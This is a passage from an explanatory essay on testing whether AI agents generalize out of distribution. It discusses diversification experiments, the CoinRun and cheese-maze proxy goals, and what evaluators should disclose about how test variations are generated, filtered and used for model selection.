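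In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied this dependence in two related methods. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, so that in training a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. They then varied how often the unlabelled pictures kept this pairing. Each method worked best at a particular rate, and its accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other rates. As the pairing became complete, accuracy dropped to chance, because the unlabelled pictures no longer separated the digit from the vehicle. Training more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement.

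These are classification experiments, but the same limit applies to an agent that learns from variations written by a language model. If none of the variations separates the cheese from the green panel, a method like ACE has no examples to learn the difference from. When some variations do separate them, ACE could help find proxies as well as repair agents, since the images it shows to a person may reveal a proxy nobody had thought of.

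### What an evaluation should disclose

Readers can judge how far a test set was held out only if the researchers describe how they made it. If a language model wrote the variations, the researchers should name the model and version, publish the prompts, and say whether the same model also wrote the training variations. The prompts matter because one that mentions CoinRun, or uses a moved coin as an example, already gives the model one of the changes. If people edited the output or chose among the model's suggestions, the researchers should also say what those people knew about the agent's likely proxy.

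Researchers should also list the kinds of change in the training and test sets, with the number of levels and the agent's score for each kind, because an overall average can hide complete failure on one kind. Suppose 80 of 100 test levels only rearrange the walls and the agent solves 95% of them, while the other 20 move the cheese and it solves none. The average is 76%, which readers might attribute to ordinary difficulty.

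Rejecting levels can distort the result further. If an automatic check had wrongly removed the 20 levels with moved cheese as unsolvable, the same agent would have scored 95%. Researchers should report how many levels each check removed and why, and keep the rejected levels so others can examine them. Levels that don't compile are harmless to discard, unlike levels that only seem too hard.

Evaluators should report what the trainers and the agent saw before the final test. A set of levels is no longer held out if the trainers used it to choose between methods, even if no agent trained on it. Suppose trainers compare 20 equally good methods, each with a true success rate of 70%, on 100 test levels. If the errors are independent, the best score will be about 79% on average, by chance alone.

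Choosing when to stop training raises the same problem. In each CoinRun run, Shah and colleagues trained the network for up to 500,000 updates and kept the version with the best mean reward. Choosing a version by its reward on ordinary training levels keeps the levels with moved coins held out, whereas using those levels to choose would not. Daniels and colleagues chose settings by the method's own loss on separate labelled training examples and unlabelled new ones, which avoided using test labels. However, they did use the true test labels to decide which classifier corresponded to which concept when they calculated their main results.

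If a held-out variation exposes a wrong goal, the designers should add it to training. They then need a new variation for the next test, preferably from a source that hasn't seen the first one.
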